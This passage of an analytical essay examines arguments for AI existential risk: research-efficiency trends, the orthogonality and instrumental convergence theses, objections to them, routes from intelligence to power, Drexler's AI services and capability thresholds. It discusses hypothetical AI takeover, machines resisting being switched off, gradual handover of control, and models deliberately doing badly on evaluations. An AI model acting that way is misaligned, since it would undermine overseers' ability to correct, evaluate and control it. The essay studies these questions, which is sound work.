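*TasteVal* comes close to testing the proportionality thesis. It tests how well models choose experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts on it with less than half the computation. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Each doubling now comes with a rise of 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, down from 15.7 points earlier.

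Models need much less computation than before to reach a given result, which looks like a growing return on general capability. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly. Compared with the experts' results, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. For a self-improving system, the trend in quality may matter more, because each generation has to be better than the last as well as take less computation to produce.

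The researchers also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments for new ideas, and found no component that was not already in the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required new ideas. Real research often has no ready-made score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

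*TasteVal* applies its figures to the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI progress. This raises the forecast's probability of an intelligence explosion from better research judgment alone from 51% to 88%, and moves its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The researchers call these naive extrapolations, which assume that a trend on eight tasks, each using one chip, also holds for the much larger experiments at leading companies. *TasteVal* also does not test whether models can choose problems worth solving.

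Choosing problems may be harder for models than choosing experiments. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than those in the scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is some evidence for the obstacle Chalmers described, in which improving one research ability does not improve the others.

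*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times as fast. AI's help with research could be one cause, but so could more computation or better ideas from people. The figures measure how well the models predict OpenAI's own code, so they don't mean that intelligence is growing seven times as fast.

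Kaplan wrote in December that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This weakens Thorstad's argument from chip factories and physical limits, since AI can improve an algorithm without waiting for a new factory. But Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If finding a better algorithm takes many large experiments, the supply of chips can still limit progress.

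Together, this evidence makes a period of unusually fast progress more plausible than it was when Thorstad wrote. It does not show that each generation of AI now designs a better successor without people, nor does it support predictions of growth over many orders of magnitude.

### The orthogonality thesis

Worry about a fast-improving AI depends largely on the assumption that greater intelligence does not reliably bring better goals. Bostrom defended this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by proposing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). On this view, a superintelligence could have the final goal of curing disease or of making as many paperclips as possible.

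Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends, which is close to instrumental rationality. If the word also covered wisdom or concern for others, the thesis would be false by definition, because an agent with terrible goals would not count as intelligent. Such an agent would still be dangerous, because the new definition would not change its abilities.

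The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that different combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people sometimes infer from this that a hostile AI is likely, which is a much stronger claim. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial mind need not care about loyalty or reputation as people do, which is a good reason not to assume that AI will be moral. But developers train models on human writing and reward some kinds of behaviour, so the likely goals of an actual AI depend on how that training works.

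Bostrom adds the instrumental convergence thesis to argue that many possible goals could make a machine dangerous. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. A machine with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of finding cures would both have some reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Either machine would need to be able to plan for these things, but could do so without disliking people.

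### Müller and Cannon's objection

An argument is invalid if it relies on a word that changes meaning between its premises. "Banks lend money, and the Thames has banks, so the Thames has something that lends money" fails for this reason. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make the same charge against the standard argument for existential risk, which they reconstruct as follows:

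1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon say that premise 1 needs general intelligence and premise 2 only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. A chess engine is very good at its one goal, but it evaluates only moves on the board. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to consider the world beyond its assigned task. They think such an AI could also reflect on its goals, so we can't assume it would keep its original goal. If both premises use the same notion of intelligence, at least one of them is false.

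The most direct reply is that both premises can use the same notion of intelligence. An AI whose only aim is to raise a factory's output might consider new machinery, bribery, hacking a rival or rewriting its own software. It might also ask whether output is worth raising, but if output is all it cares about, it has no other standard by which to answer no. It can therefore think about its goal without having a reason to give it up. People, too, can understand moral arguments without always acting on them.

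Müller and Cannon could answer that some goals are mistaken and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise this. This would require a moral truth that the AI could both discover and be motivated by. Thorstad mentions that greater general intelligence might improve moral reasoning, but adds that this would threaten the orthogonality thesis only if the AI had suitable moral motivation. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether understanding a moral truth is enough to motivate anyone, so it would be unwise to rely on such motivation for safety.

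Reflection might not help us even if it did change an AI's goals. An AI could decide that making paperclips was pointless and adopt another goal that was just as bad for people. It could also gain control of something important before it reflected.

The objection is valuable because it makes defenders of the argument specify what they mean by "intelligence". The version of the argument that survives the objection uses the word for a broad skill at working out consequences and finding ways to achieve goals. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, although they don't attribute that danger to superintelligence. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how broad the skill has to be before people can no longer stop the AI.

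### From intelligence to power

An AI could be extremely intelligent and still have little power, just as a brilliant prisoner can plan an escape and remain locked in. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that emerged quickly could gain a decisive advantage through "cognitive superpowers" such as hacking, strategy, persuasion and inventing technology. This argument assumes that intelligence includes abilities that give control over people and things, or is a reliable way of getting them.

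Supporters often compare our position to that of gorillas, whose survival depends more on human choices than on their own. But a lone person without tools has little power over a gorilla, because human power depends on technology, institutions and knowledge that billions of people built up over thousands of years. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people can choose not to give a machine power applies here too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people, particularly teams with good tools, at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

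The comparison with gorillas still holds in a weaker form. Gorillas can't use a library, but a language model has already learned from much of what people have written, and companies give it tools. An AI would therefore not have to build a civilisation from nothing.

In a conflict, numbers matter as well as ability. In the engineer Frederick Lanchester's simple model of battle, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of the number of fighters. A force outnumbered ten to one would need fighters 100 times as effective to be equal. Real conflicts are more complicated, but the model shows why a large advantage in ability might not be enough for a single AI system to win, and why the ability to run many copies could matter as much as intelligence.

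Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts are strongest against a sudden takeover by one machine, because chaotic events are hard for any forecaster to predict and careful people can restrict a system's access to money, networks and laboratories. Their doubts are weaker when people hand over power gradually. A company whose AI manages its accounts better than its staff do has a reason to let the AI approve payments, and a rival that insists on human approval may fall behind. The AI might then gain a good deal of control without outwitting anyone.

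Thorstad thinks that arguments that don't assume an intelligence explosion face extra difficulties. Slower progress gives competitors time to catch up and people time to react, so a single AI is less likely to dominate. Some recent arguments replace Bostrom's superpowers with ordinary abilities, such as hacking, earning money and influencing people. Thorstad replies that financial disasters and even misfired weapons fall far short of an existential catastrophe, and that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone probably would too. It is fair to demand this detail, but an AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, might keep planning in response to what survivors do, so the comparison doesn't settle how much harm an AI could do.

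Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence has served humans well. He notes that horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid helped kill off most species 66 million years ago, small bodies, varied diets and burrowing helped animals survive. Larger-brained birds tend to live longer, but larger-brained mammals have a higher risk of extinction because they reproduce slowly.

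Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it, for example through nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He expects even an AI with good goals to have the same problem, because it could change the world in ways it could not predict.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because they are a whole group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Our lineage has survived just as long as theirs. Slow reproduction is also irrelevant to software, which anyone with enough computers can copy. More importantly, Klotz measures how long species last, whereas arguments about AI risk concern who has control over the next few decades. He accepts that intelligence has given people extraordinary power in the short term. If he is right that this power endangers whoever holds it, his argument adds a risk that even good goals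 would not remove.

### Arguments that do not need general intelligence

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. One might translate documents, another design chips and a third train new models. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services, but no single system would have all the abilities or a lasting goal of its own.

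Drexler's services could still improve rapidly. If one service finds better training methods and another uses them to build new services, they form a loop like Good's, although no machine redesigns itself. The collection might count as one of Bostrom's collective superintelligences, but the orthogonality thesis would not obviously apply to it, because the collection as a whole might have no final goal. The main dangers would be misuse, accidents, and unplanned interactions between services.

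One objection is that customers will prefer agents, because a service that stops for instructions after every task is slower than one that decides what to do next. Developers already sell agents that work for long periods without help, so AI has not stayed as divided as it could have. But Drexler's account allows agents that pursue limited goals, and an agent that spends a week fixing a program need not have any further goal once the program works. Chalmers considered a similar approach, in which AI would answer questions or carry out set tasks without goals of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step but would probably be unstable in the long run, because someone would eventually build autonomous systems.

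Safety rules for individual abilities do not require a judgment about general intelligence. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for hacking if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development.

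These rules suit systems with uneven abilities. Suppose one model scores 9 out of 10 at hacking and 1 in nine other areas, while another scores 5 in all ten. A rule that restricted any model with an average above 4 would restrict the second, which averages 5, and allow the first, which averages 1.8 but is much better at hacking. A separate limit of 7 for hacking would restrict the first model.

Evaluators can test for self-improvement in the same way. METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks and ten working days of access to the model. Answering that question doesn't require deciding whether the model is generally intelligent. But the answer also depends on the company, because faster coding will help less if researchers are already waiting for chips.

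These rules cover only the dangers that someone has listed in advance. A model might stay below every threshold and still be dangerous because it combines moderate skill at hacking, persuasion and earning money. A test could also underestimate a model if the evaluators used a poor harness or the model deliberately did badly. If machines have a general intelligence that underlies their other abilities, evaluators could treat a rise in a general index as a warning of dangers that nobody has listed. They will need a test for each ability if models have many separate ones.

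The table shows which notion of intelligence each argument requires and what is left if nothing fits that notion.

| Argument | Notion of intelligence required | What is left if the notion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Superhuman ability at everything, including designing machines | Chalmers's version, which needs only an ability that amplifies itself |
| Chalmers's version without intelligence | Skill at creating systems with more of the same skill, linked to other important abilities | Rapid progress in one field, or a shorter burst of improvement |
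| Orthogonality thesis | Skill at finding means to any goal | Very capable machines with bad goals, under another name |
| The standard argument for existential risk | Broad skill at finding means, which does not by itself fix the goal | Serious damage from AI that people design or use badly |
| From intelligence to power | Abilities that give control over people and resources | Danger from AI that people choose to put in control |
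| Drexler's AI services | Many limited skills, with no general intelligence in any one system | Misuse and accidents involving individual services |
| Thresholds for single abilities | One ability that evaluators can test, such as hacking | Limits on a system's access and use, whatever its abilities |
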